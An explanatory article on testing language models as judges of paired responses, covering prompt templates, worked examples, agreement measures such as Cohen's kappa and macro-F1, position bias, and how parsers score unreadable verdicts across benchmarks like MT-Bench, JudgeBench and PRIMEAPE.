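# Comparing language models as judges fairly: one-shot prompts, shared templates and the rule-based reading of free-text verdicts

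## How a language model is tested as a judge

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written prompt. Developers need to know which of two models answers better, but most requests have no answer key. A good travel itinerary, for example, can take many forms. Human readers can choose between two answers, but their time is expensive. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report that annotators for *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages, spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair at 25 dollars an hour, or about five dollars a pair.

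Researchers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave this practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and published an early systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. These judges' verdicts now help to rank models on public benchmarks and select training data for new ones.

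A judge can be wrong, so researchers test it. They collect pairs of responses that people have already labelled, ask the judge for a verdict on each pair, and count how often the verdict matches the human label. Anyone who proposes a new judge or judging method also runs existing models, called baseline judges, on the same pairs for comparison.

### One comparison, step by step

Each item in such a test consists of one instruction and two responses to it. (A judge can also score a single response on a scale, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment, as distinct from pairwise comparison.) Suppose the instruction is "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" Response A recommends six minutes, and Response B recommends twelve in a longer, friendlier paragraph.

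The researcher puts these three texts into a template, the fixed wording of the judge's prompt, with a slot for each. The template usually contains a rubric, the written criteria for the decision, and a request to state the verdict in a particular form. The judge replies in free text, perhaps two sentences about egg yolks followed by the line "Verdict: A".

The judge gives its verdict in free text, so a parser, a program that applies fixed rules to that text, extracts the label. A simple parser searches for the word "Verdict" followed by a colon, reads what comes next, and returns A, B or tie. The researcher then compares this label with the reference label, which a human annotator gave. If the two match, the item counts as an agreement.

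A parser can find a verdict unreadable or misread it. If the judge ends with "I prefer the first response", the simple parser finds no verdict line and returns nothing, although the answer is clear to any reader. If the judge writes "Verdict: A is shorter, but B is the one I would choose", the same parser returns A, although the judge chose B. Misread verdicts are harder to detect because they look like ordinary labels in the table, while unreadable ones leave gaps that a researcher can count.

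In early tests, weak judges often gave verdicts that parsing rules could not read. Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and found that 22.5 to 78.8 percent of its outputs were in the wrong format, depending on the template. Many were plain sentences such as "Answer A is better than answer B".

### A template, without and with a worked example

A short pairwise template might read as follows. The words in braces mark the slots.

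```
Decide which of two responses to an instruction is better.
Look first at correctness, then at whether the response does
what the instruction asks, then at clarity. If neither response
is better, the verdict is tie.
```

Write one or two sentences of reasoning. Then end with one line
in exactly one of these forms:
Verdict: A
Verdict: B
Verdict: tie

Instruction: {instruction}
Response A: {response_a}
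Response B: {response_b}
```

Published templates differ mainly in the length of the rubric and the form of the verdict. Zheng and colleagues asked for the verdict as a letter in double square brackets, and the main prompt of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) keeps nearly all of their wording.

The second version adds one solved item and leaves everything else as it was.

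```
Decide which of two responses to an instruction is better.
Look first at correctness, then at whether the response does
what the instruction asks, then at clarity. If neither response
is better, the verdict is tie.
```

Write one or two sentences of reasoning. Then end with one line
in exactly one of these forms:
Verdict: A
Verdict: B
Verdict: tie

Here is a worked example.

Instruction: Name the capital of Australia.
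Response A: Sydney, the largest city in the country.
Response B: Canberra.
Response A names the wrong city. Response B is correct.
Verdict: B

Now judge this pair.

Instruction: {instruction}
Response A: {response_a}
Response B: {response_b}
```

The added lines show the format in use and the rubric being applied, with correctness outweighing detail. In the example, it also happens that B wins, that B is the shorter response, and that the question has one right answer. If a judge agrees with people more often under the second template, any of these features could be the reason.

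### Two meanings of "one-shot"

The second template is a one-shot prompt. The term goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In that paper, a zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task in ordinary language, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several. The demonstrations do not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

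"One-shot" can also mean done in a single attempt, so a reader could easily take a "one-shot judge" to be a model that the researcher calls only once per item. "Single-call" is a clearer name for that arrangement, which is the usual way to run a judge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes standard LLM judging as "direct single-pass evaluation" and contrasts it with newer systems that plan, keep a memory and use tools. *Jury Duty* (2026) simply allowed repeat calls. When a judge did not reply with one whole number from 1 to 5, as required, the researchers asked again up to five times, with a stricter instruction each time.

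The number of examples in the prompt and the number of calls to the judge can be set independently. Mikhailov and colleagues used zero-shot prompts and collected one completion per judge, while another team could combine a worked example with five retries. Both choices affect fairness. Retries recover verdicts that would otherwise be unreadable, but under a rule like the one in *Jury Duty*, a judge that takes three attempts answers a different prompt from a judge whose first reply fits the pattern.

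### Why baseline judges receive the same prompt

Suppose a team builds a new judge, tries forty wordings of its prompt, keeps the best, and reports 72 percent agreement with human labels. It then runs a baseline judge with a stock prompt and reports 68 percent. The four-point difference could just as well come from tuning only one of the prompts as from a better judge, and we can't tell which from the two figures alone.

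*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) describes a general problem in the field, which is that judges are compared while several settings change at once. Between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two well-known benchmarks that use a judge to rank chat models, the judge model, the prompt, the type of score and the set of instructions all changed, so a reader cannot tell which change mattered. The paper treats the prompt and the parsing method as settings of the judge, just like the choice of model. Five output formats and four yes-or-no options, such as whether the judge first writes its own answer, gave 80 prompts. Combining these with seven models, four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness in the output) and a choice between judging the answers in one order or both gave 4,480 possible judges.

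Researchers usually give every judge the same prompt, so that differences between judges cannot come from the wording and no team can favour its own judge by putting less work into the prompts for rival judges. Mikhailov and colleagues, for example, compared their twelve judges using one shared prompt per language.

### Three measures of agreement

Once each item has a verdict and a reference label, the researcher summarizes them in a number. The table below shows an invented example of 100 items, with human labels in the rows and the judge's labels in the columns.

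| Human label | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 6 | 1 | 40 |
| B | 9 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| Tie | 8 | 14 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of items on which the two labels match. The matches lie on the diagonal and total 33 + 20 + 8 = 61, so agreement is 61 percent.

Some of those matches would occur even if the judge ignored the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

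kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random at their actual rates. The human chose A for 40 percent of items and the judge for 50 percent, so both would choose A by chance in 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of cases. For B the product is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and for ties 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. The sum is 0.35. With an observed agreement of 0.61, kappa is (0.61 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

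Macro-F1 asks how well the judge handles each label separately. For the label A, precision is the share of the judge's A verdicts that were right (33 of 50, or 0.66), and recall is the share of the human A labels that the judge found (33 of 40, or 0.825). F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to twice the matches divided by the sum of the row and column totals:

- F1 for A: 66 / 90 = 0.73
- F1 for B: 40 / 70 = 0.57
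- F1 for tie: 16 / 40 = 0.40

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.57. The judge's weakness on ties, which percent agreement hides, pulls the average down.

A judge that always answered A would agree with the human on 40 percent of these items, but its kappa would be 0 and its macro-F1 only 0.19. The gap between accuracy and kappa widens when one label dominates. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a yes-or-no criterion that 10 percent of items meet, where a judge that always answers "no" reaches 90 percent accuracy with a kappa of 0. With the real labels in PRIMEAPE, a baseline that always returns the most common human label reaches 66.0 percent accuracy, and only one of the twelve judges does better. The baseline's macro-F1 is 28.3 on a scale of 100, and nine of the twelve judges exceed that.

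*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) asked models to mark trivia answers as correct or incorrect, and a later version of the paper replaced kappa with Scott's pi. Kappa computes chance agreement from each rater's own label rates, so it partly removes the effect of a difference between the raters that the measure should reflect. Scott's pi pools the two raters' rates first, which gives 0.39 instead of 0.40 for the table above. The choice between the two measures matters less here than correcting for chance at all. In the trivia test, the judge Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80 percent of the time, yet its Scott's pi was 0.59.

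All three measures require a label for every item. Coverage, or the valid-verdict rate, is the share of expected verdicts that the parser returns. It can be higher than strict format compliance, the share of outputs that follow the requested format exactly, because a tolerant parser can also read answers that depart from the format. In the main condition of PRIMEAPE, strict compliance averaged 76.9 percent and coverage 90.5 percent. Verdicts that the parser misreads still count as covered. The effect of missing verdicts on an agreement figure depends on whether the researcher drops those items or counts them as errors, as Mikhailov and colleagues do for accuracy and macro-F1.

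### Ties and position bias

People call ties more often on some criteria than on others. PRIMEAPE's annotators called a tie in 94.6 percent of judgments about safety and in 13.8 percent of those about overall quality. Model judges tend to name a winner more often than people do, so how a test handles ties can change its result considerably.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer a response because of its place in the prompt. The standard check is to judge every pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. A judge that answers A both times has chosen the same slot but different responses. Zheng and colleagues ran this check on pairs of very similar answers, obtained by sending each question to GPT-3.5 twice. GPT-4 chose consistently in 65.0 percent of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 23.8 percent and favoured the first slot in 75.0 percent. The test was deliberately hard and those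 models are now several generations old, but newer models also show the bias. On PRIMEAPE's more varied pairs, the twelve judges kept their verdicts after the swap in 64.8 percent of cases on average, ranging from 31.1 percent for the small Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4 percent for Claude-Sonnet-4.

Researchers combine the two verdicts in several ways. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same response wins in both orders, and record a tie otherwise. Salinas and colleagues describe averaging the verdicts, with 0 for one response, 1 for the other and 0.5 for a tie. Under either method, a judge that contradicts itself produces the same result as one that finds the responses equal. The methods differ when a response wins in one order and ties in the other, because averaging gives 0.25 or 0.75 while the stricter rule records a tie.

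How ties are counted can change the agreement rate a lot. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 66 percent of 1,343 votes when they included ties and counted contradictions as ties. When they excluded ties, agreement was 85 percent on the remaining 859 votes. Random answers would score about 33 percent with ties and 50 percent without. The human experts agreed with one another in 63 percent of cases with ties and 81 percent without, so the reference labels also depend on which expert gave them.

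Judging in both orders and using a shared prompt each address a known source of unfairness, but two others can still affect any table of judge scores. The shared wording may suit some judges better than others, since a model whose training included many prompts of that kind may have an advantage that has little to do with its judgment. The parser may also handle one judge's phrasing better than another's, and return labels that don't match the verdicts the judge gave.

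## What published comparisons do about prompts and unreadable verdicts

Papers that compare judges seldom discuss prompts and parsing rules at length, but many print their templates in an appendix, and some also state how they handled outputs that the parser could not read. The papers show which conventions researchers follow. They also contain gaps and contradictions, some of which affect how far a reader can trust the scores.

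### MT-Bench and its error column

Several later templates borrow from the one that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Under that template, the model must act as an impartial judge and consider six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must give a short explanation and must not favour a response for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. It then ends with a verdict in brackets, A or B for the preferred assistant or C for a tie.

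The brackets make the verdict easier to parse. A judge that explains its verdict will probably mention A and B several times before giving it, but a letter in double brackets rarely appears in ordinary prose. The parser only has to find the brackets and return the letter inside them.

Zheng and colleagues tested Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for position bias with this template, and their results include an "Error" column for outputs in the wrong format. The test used one pair of answers for each of the 80 questions, so a single error is 1.25 percent. GPT-4 made no errors, Claude-v1 made one and GPT-3.5 made two. With a second version of the prompt, which renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 made three errors each. The column is separate from the ones for consistent and biased verdicts, and the four shares add up to 100 percent, so readers can see what share of each judge's outputs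 had the wrong format.

The agreement figures in the same paper are harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues' rule for contradictory verdicts does not cover verdicts in the wrong format. On a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, they compared human votes with 3,066 verdicts from GPT-4, 3,062 from Claude and 3,061 from GPT-3.5. The paper does not explain why these counts differ, but perhaps they dropped a few unreadable outputs. The handling of unreadable outputs hardly matters when there are so few, but it could decide the result for a judge like Vicuna-13B, which often got the format wrong.

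### Three conventions for the prompt

The simplest convention is to give every judge the same template. Zheng and colleagues did this, as did Mikhailov and colleagues within each language of PRIMEAPE. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also did it in *HREF*, a benchmark for how well models follow instructions. They turned their human annotators' guidelines into a template with two worked examples and gave it to GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and two Llama 3.1 models. People and models therefore worked from nearly the same instructions, which is a good reason to choose this wording.

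A shared template can still favour one judge. Lyu and colleagues compared four versions of their template, but only with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge. Its agreement with people ranged from 65.6 to 68.4 percent, and the version they use did best. The same Llama model was also the best of the four judges. When the prompt included a human-written reference answer, it agreed with people 67.9 percent of the time, against 66.4 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. That 1.5-point lead is smaller than the 2.8-point gap between Llama's best and worst templates. GPT-4-Turbo might have done better with one of the other versions, but Lyu and colleagues did not test it with them.

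Under a second convention, each judge keeps the official template that its developers released. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to compare judges built by other teams. The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, so the reference label records correctness instead of human preference. Most of the judges were fine-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained an existing model further on examples of judging. Such a model has learned from one layout and may do badly with another, which is the main argument for keeping its official template.

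The drawback is that the judges no longer answer in the same form. Prometheus 2 writes feedback, then "[RESULT]" and a letter. JudgeLM starts with two scores from 1 to 10, while Auto-J ends with a sentence that begins "So, the final decision is". Each judge therefore needs its own parser. PandaLM and Auto-J can also call a tie, which Prometheus 2 and the judges from the company Skywork cannot do.

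Tan and colleagues also had to change some settings around the templates. They set the temperature to zero for every judge they could control. PandaLM and JudgeLM can take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the team cut the beginnings of long answers and kept the ends, where the final result usually appears. They limited JudgeLM to 16 tokens of output, enough for its two scores, to leave more room for the answers. The prompt wording stayed the same, but a judge given only the end of a mathematical argument has a harder task than one given all of it.

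The third convention is to adapt an official template slightly to a new task. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), most questions come with four responses, only one of which is correct. For this task, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* prints another version of the MT-Bench template, with four assistants instead of two, the letters A to D as options, and an instruction that the judge must choose one.

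Even this small change can cause a parser to misread verdicts. In MT-Bench the letter C means a tie, but in the new version it means the third assistant. If a team reused the MT-Bench parser unchanged, it would record a tie every time the judge chose the third response. The error wouldn't lower coverage, because the parser would still assign a label to every A, B or C verdict.

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues gave thirteen general-purpose models the same template, taken from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The first experiment compares finished judges as a user would download them, while the second compares models under one set of instructions. Both comparisons are reasonable, but their scores do not belong in the same ranking unless the reader knows that the prompts differed.

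### Ties and invalid verdicts in JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues presented each of the 350 pairs in both orders, which gave 700 judgments per judge. For the fine-tuned judges, they published the number of times each one chose A, chose B, called a tie or gave an output they could not extract a decision from. The last column below shows each judge's accuracy over the 350 pairs.

| Judge | A | B | Tie | Invalid | Accuracy (%) |
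|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 45 | 114 | 479 | 62 | 13.1 |
| Prometheus2-7b | 395 | 232 | 0 | 73 | 34.9 |
| Prometheus2-8x7b | 331 | 328 | 0 | 41 | 40.3 |
| Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b | 239 | 215 | 0 | 246 | 39.4 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 399 | 229 | 72 | 0 | 25.1 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 355 | 312 | 33 | 0 | 26.9 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 344 | 264 | 92 | 0 | 35.7 |
| Auto-J | 289 | 378 | 33 | 0 | 36.6 |
| Skywork-8B | 346 | 354 | 0 | 0 | 53.4 |
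| Skywork-70B | 390 | 310 | 0 | 0 | 57.4 |

A pair counts as correct if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. Contradictions and double ties count as errors. PandaLM could hardly score well under this rule, because it named a winner in only 159 of its 700 judgments. Its score of 13.1 percent mainly reflects how often it called ties on a benchmark where a tie is never the right answer. We can learn little from the score about how often PandaLM prefers a wrong answer to a correct one.

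The scoring rule also lowers the score expected from random guessing. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the 700 judgments would pick the right answer in both orders for only about a quarter of the pairs. Tan and colleagues instead use a random baseline of 50 percent and conclude that most fine-tuned judges fall well below it. JudgeLM-7B and JudgeLM-13B, at 25.1 and 26.9 percent, are far below that baseline but close to the score expected from coin tossing.

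The three Prometheus 2 models produced 360 of the 422 invalid judgments, including "10/10", "3" and "Neither A nor B". The models may have output numbers because their developers had also trained them to score single responses. Most people would read "Neither A nor B" as a tie, but the Prometheus 2 template has no tie option, so the output is invalid. If the template had included one, a tolerant parser could have read the same words as a tie.

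The number of invalid judgments for Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b is uncertain. The paper's table lists 246 invalid judgments and 215 for B, while the main text gives 215 as the invalid count. The row total cannot show which is correct, because it is 700 even if the two numbers are swapped. The stated scoring rule also does not cover pairs with one valid and one invalid judgment. If 246 is correct, invalid judgments affect between 123 and 246 pairs, or 35 to 70 percent of the benchmark.

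Judges using the Arena-Hard template could write up to 4,096 tokens. If the parser found no verdict by then, for example because the judge was still reasoning, the judge could write another 4,096. Tan and colleagues describe no such extension for the fine-tuned judges. An extension would have done little for an answer like "10/10", which was finished but in the wrong form. Still, the two groups worked under different rules, which is relevant when comparing Prometheus 2 with GPT-4o.

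Tan and colleagues parsed text more carefully when they built the answer key. To decide which responses to multiple-choice questions were correct, they asked the responding model to write its chosen letter five times in a row, and a program searched for that string. The program missed one response that identified the right option but ended in "IIIIi", with a lowercase last letter. They therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check the responses too, and excluded any on which the two methods disagreed. The methods agreed on 97.7 percent of GPT-4o's responses and 99.5 percent of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's. The paper reports no similar second check of the judges' verdicts.

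### Five ways to score an unreadable verdict

Suppose a judge gives a readable verdict on 80 of 100 items and matches the human label on 60 of those 80. The other 20 outputs are unreadable. The table shows five ways to turn these results into percent agreement, with invented numbers where a rule needs more information.

| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the unreadable items | 60 of 80 | 75% |
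| Count them as errors | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Give half credit for each | (60 + 10) of 100 | 70% |
| Record them all as A, when people chose A on 12 of the 20 | (60 + 12) of 100 | 72% |
| Ask again, get 9 more matches and count the rest as errors | (60 + 9) of 100 | 69% |

In HREF, Lyu and colleagues **drop the item** from the win rate when the judge's verdict cannot be parsed. The judge compares each model's response with that of a fixed opponent, and the model's score is its win rate. The template asks the judge to reply with only "A", "B" or "tie". The parser tidies the output and accepts it only if what remains is exactly one of those answers. A parser this strict will rarely misread a verdict, but it would reject "Response A", even though the meaning is clear. Readers also can't tell how many items were dropped unless the researcher reports coverage, and dropping them can make a judge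 look better than it is if its format fails mostly on difficult items.

Mikhailov and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as an error. The resulting score measures how often a user would get a correct and usable verdict from the judge. It also mixes the ability to judge with the ability to follow a format, so a judge that chooses well but formats its verdicts poorly can score the same as one that chooses poorly but formats them well.

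*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) applies a similar rule to ties. A judge gives each of the four responses in a RewardBench 2 item a whole-number score from 1 to 10, and the item counts as correct only if the right response alone has the highest score. The stated aim is to avoid rewarding judges that fail to tell responses apart. The rule also lowers the chance level. A judge that scored responses at random would succeed on 20.25 percent of items instead of 25 percent, because the top score would sometimes be tied. Averaging the scores from several calls makes ties rarer, which moves the chance level back towards 25 percent. Part of any gain from averaging could therefore come from having fewer ties, rather than from the judge getting better at recognizing good responses.

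**Giving half credit** treats a missing verdict like a coin toss between two responses. HREF applies half credit to ties, although the paper counts a tie as half a win in one passage and as a full win for the model under test in another. The parsing procedure may explain the discrepancy. It records "tie" as a win for the response in slot B and reverses the result when the responses are swapped. If it reverses ties too, a tie is a full win in one order and a loss in the other. HREF chooses the order at random, so a tie would be worth half a win on average.

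If a team records every unreadable verdict as one fixed label, the effect on a judge's score depends on how common that label is among the human judgments. Recording them all as ties, for example, helps a judge with poor formatting on criteria where people usually call ties. Such a judge would gain a lot on PRIMEAPE's safety criterion, where annotators nearly always called a tie.

**Asking again.** *Jury Duty* sent the request again with stricter wording, and Tan and colleagues let a judge finish the text it had started. Neither method guarantees a verdict for every item, so a researcher who asks again still needs one of the other rules for items that have no verdict.

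### How RewardBench scores its judges

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which rate responses while another model is in training. Each item has a prompt, a response that people have verified as better, and a worse one. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the better one gets the higher score. Equal scores do not count as a win. Accuracy is the share of wins, and random scoring gives 50 percent.

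This rule works well for reward models because they always return a number. The leaderboard of Lambert and colleagues also includes generative models, which write their verdicts as text and can fail to give a readable one. When such a model returns neither a preference nor a score, the rule doesn't determine how to score it, so the result depends on the code that interprets its text.

The later benchmark gives generative judges a shared default prompt, but developers can submit an official one for their own model. According to a copy of the project's instructions on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, a generative judge normally sees all four responses at once and picks the best, but in an alternative mode it rates each response separately. Readers can therefore compare two scores only if they know which prompt and mode produced each. The modes also fail in different ways, since separate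 ratings can easily produce ties, which are impossible when the judge picks one response.

*RewardBench 2* has a group of questions called Ties, each with several equally correct answers. The name does not refer to a judge being unable to decide. To do well, a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the spread of scores among the correct answers. Some of these questions have more than 20 responses, so the code always uses the rating mode for them.

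### An audit of 24 papers

The cases above come from a handful of papers. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on language models as judges, including those that introduced MT-Bench, PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2. For each, they recorded what kind of output the judge produces, which agreement measures the paper reports, and how the paper bears on their own argument about those measures. They placed eleven papers mainly under graded scores, seven under pairwise choices, three under yes-or-no verdicts, two under panels of several judges, and one under verdicts with more than two categories.

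They found that researchers treat ties, invalid outputs, refusals and answers such as "cannot assess" in different ways. Some exclude these outputs, while others count them under a valid label. Papers almost never present the treatment as a deliberate choice. The individual papers fit this pattern. HREF states its parsing rule in an appendix, and JudgeBench counts invalid outputs without fully explaining how they affect the score.

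The audit supports this finding only in general terms. Its published table has no column for invalid outputs, so readers cannot count how many of the 24 papers drop them, relabel them or do not specify a rule. The notes on individual papers mention ties in only a few cases, such as MT-Bench. Rao and Callison-Burch describe their paper as an analysis with reporting guidelines, not a comprehensive survey. The audit is good evidence that practice varies and that researchers seldom explain it, but it does not show which rule is most common.

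To address the problem, their guidelines recommend that researchers report, next to every agreement figure, how they handled ties and invalid outputs and how often each occurred. Researchers who exclude items should also report coverage. These additions take almost no extra work, because anyone who has computed an agreement figure already has the counts.

### What the documents leave open

Papers and their appendices can show which convention a team followed, but usually not how much that choice changed the result. Measuring the effect requires running the same judges on the same items with two prompts, or scoring the same outputs under two rules.

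In JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9 percent with a short template that required only a choice, and 56.6 percent with the Arena-Hard template. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model, scored about 7 percent with both, but for different reasons. It chose response A in 624 of 700 judgments with the short template and called a tie in 618 of 700 with the Arena-Hard template. The Arena-Hard template has the judge write its own answer first, requires an explanation and allows ties, so these results cannot show which of these differences affected the judgments.

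The MT-Bench comparison is cleaner because Zheng and colleagues changed only the assistants' names in the prompt. GPT-4's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose by only about one percentage point, while Claude-v1's rose by 32 points, to 56.2 percent. The gap between the two judges shrank from 41 points to 10. The two judges shared a prompt in each version, so sharing a template did not by itself determine the size of the gap. However, the test measured consistency, not agreement with people.

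The size of the effect is even harder to estimate from the published counts of unreadable verdicts. Anywhere from none to all of PandaLM's 62 invalid judgments could contain a correct preference, and a reader would need the text of those outputs to tell how many do.

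## One benchmark followed from prompt to score

Mikhailov and colleagues published PRIMEAPE in November 2026, and their paper documents nearly every step between the prompt and the score. It includes the prompts, the parser's rules and each judge's coverage in each language. Readers can therefore see how far a judge's score depends on its prompt and its formatting, which most published comparisons do not show.

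### The pairs and the five verdicts

The English part of the benchmark has 125 instructions, including general questions, requests for advice and news articles to summarize. Mikhailov and colleagues translated 20 of them into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Five language models answered each instruction, which gives ten pairs of responses per instruction. The annotators rejected 245 pairs, leaving 2,205, of which 1,242 are in English.

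For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In the main condition, the judge must give all five verdicts in one reply, so the parser should find 11,025 verdicts per judge.

None of the prompts contains a worked example, so PRIMEAPE can't show what one would add. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives a hint. It describes an earlier competition on the English pairs with four labels: A, B, both good and both bad. The competition's baseline, Llama-3.1-8B with a zero-shot prompt, reached an average accuracy of 29.7 percent. The winning team used a much smaller model, put similar solved items in its prompt, and reached 57.0 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from truthfulness and safety, where people seldom prefer one response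 to the other. The baseline did better on overall quality, by 49.6 to 39.4 percent. The examples may mainly have shown the model how common each label is, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

### Three prompts and a vote

Mikhailov and colleagues wrote three prompts, P0, P1 and P2, and translated each into the other six languages. The prompts use the same five verdicts but differ in several details.

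| | P0 | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role given to the judge | Expert evaluator | None | Impartial judge |
| Criteria | Questions, with repeated reminders of the language | Short definitions | Questions |
| Meaning of a tie | Not explained | Equally good or bad | Equally good |
| Form of the verdict | Numbered lines with long labels | Bulleted lines | Plain lines |
| Text besides the verdicts | Not explicitly forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

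A vote in each language then decided which prompt to use. Each combination of judge and criterion counted as one vote for the prompt with the best score, so twelve judges and five criteria produced 60 votes per language. P0 won in French and Hindi, and P1 won in the other five languages. All twelve judges used the winning prompt for the rest of the study.

With this shared prompt, the judges scored an average of 3.2 macro-F1 points lower than with the best of the three prompts for each judge and criterion. The gap ranged from 1.9 points in Urdu to 4.9 in English. By comparison, the best judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, finished 2.6 points ahead of GPT-5. A team would probably gain less than 3.2 points by choosing one prompt per judge, because the comparison allows a judge a different prompt for every criterion, and the best of three scores is often partly due to luck.

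The vote also left out unreadable verdicts, although the final scores count them as errors. It counted how often each prompt won, but not by how much. In English, these rules selected P1, which had the lowest mean macro-F1 across the twelve judges, at 32.2 compared with 33.2 for P0 and 33.1 for P2. The next table shows macro-F1 in English for four of the judges, with coverage in brackets.

| Judge | P0 | P1 (chosen) | P2 |
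|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40.3 (100.0%) | 42.5 (100.0%) | 40.5 (99.9%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 38.4 (99.0%) | 17.5 (52.3%) | 29.9 (99.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 (99.4%) | 12.0 (31.3%) | 9.3 (20.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.5 (43.3%) | 33.3 (85.3%) | 34.8 (100.0%) |

Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, ranked second of the twelve with P0 and eleventh with P1. Qwen2.5-7B also did far better with P0 than with P1, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B did far worse. Much, but not all, of this movement follows changes in coverage. Nearly all of Phi-4-mini's verdicts were readable with both P0 and P2, yet its scores with the two prompts differed by 8.5 points.

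The paper does not explain why coverage changed so much. One possible reason is that P1 and P2 show the required format as "A/B/Tie" after each criterion, and a weak model may copy that text instead of choosing an option. Small details of format can matter, as in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026), where changing two characters of the answer format shifted compliance by 17 percentage points.

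Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the prompts on the same pairs they used for the final scores, and that separate pairs would have avoided favouring the chosen prompts. In English, this can't have raised the average score, since the chosen prompt, P1, had the lowest average. It could still help judges that happen to do better with the winning prompt. A vote based on accuracy instead of macro-F1 would have picked a different prompt in four of the seven languages, but the top judge would have stayed the same in all four.

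### How the ranking changes with the prompt

PRIMEAPE ranks the judges separately for each combination of seven languages and five criteria, 35 in all. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 combinations. No judge did so in any language for naturalness or overall quality.

First place is an unreliable measure when the leading judges are close together, and in six of the seven languages the runner-up's mean score was within about one point of the leader's. Kendall's tau uses the whole ranking, checking for every pair of judges whether two rankings put the same judge ahead. A value of 1 means they always do, and 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. Tau averaged 0.59 across PRIMEAPE's prompts, so roughly one pair of judges in five changed order when the prompt changed. Without the three judges with the lowest coverage, which stayed near the bottom, tau fell to 0.47,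 or about one pair in four.

Averaging over the criteria makes the top of the ranking steadier. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest mean macro-F1 in all seven languages with P0, in five with P1 and in four with P2. Between prompts, the mean score over all languages varied by less than one point for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4, but by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B. PRIMEAPE is therefore fairly good evidence that Gemini-2.5-Pro was the strongest of these judges, but much weaker evidence about the order of the judges below it.

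Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the prompt. Most judges ran with settings that allow some randomness, so the same prompt could have given different verdicts on a second run. Repeating the main condition once would have shown how much the ranking changes by chance. The study's 396,900 calls cost an estimated 660 dollars in total, and the repeat would have added 26,460 calls, or about 7 percent.

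### What the parser accepts

The parser searches for the name of each criterion, in English or the prompt's language, and extracts the verdict attached to it. The examples below apply its rules to the relevance criterion.

| Judge's output | Label recorded |
|---|---|
| Relevance: A | A |
| Relevance: Response A | A |
| Relevance: A/B/Tie: B | B |
| Relevance: A/B/Tie | None |
| Relevance: B/Tie | None |
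| Response A follows the instruction better. | None |

The parser also recognizes several expressions for a tie and can separate a verdict from an explanation that the judge has clearly marked off. When a judge assesses only one criterion per call, the parser accepts a verdict alone on the last line. It returns no label if the verdict is missing or ambiguous, or if the output contains conflicting verdicts or is longer than 10,000 characters.

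Under the strictest rule, shown in the last row of the table, PRIMEAPE's parser never infers a verdict from ordinary prose, even when any reader could. By contrast, the parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, takes the final "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text as the verdict if all else fails. PRIMEAPE's rule leaves more verdicts unreadable but should misread fewer.

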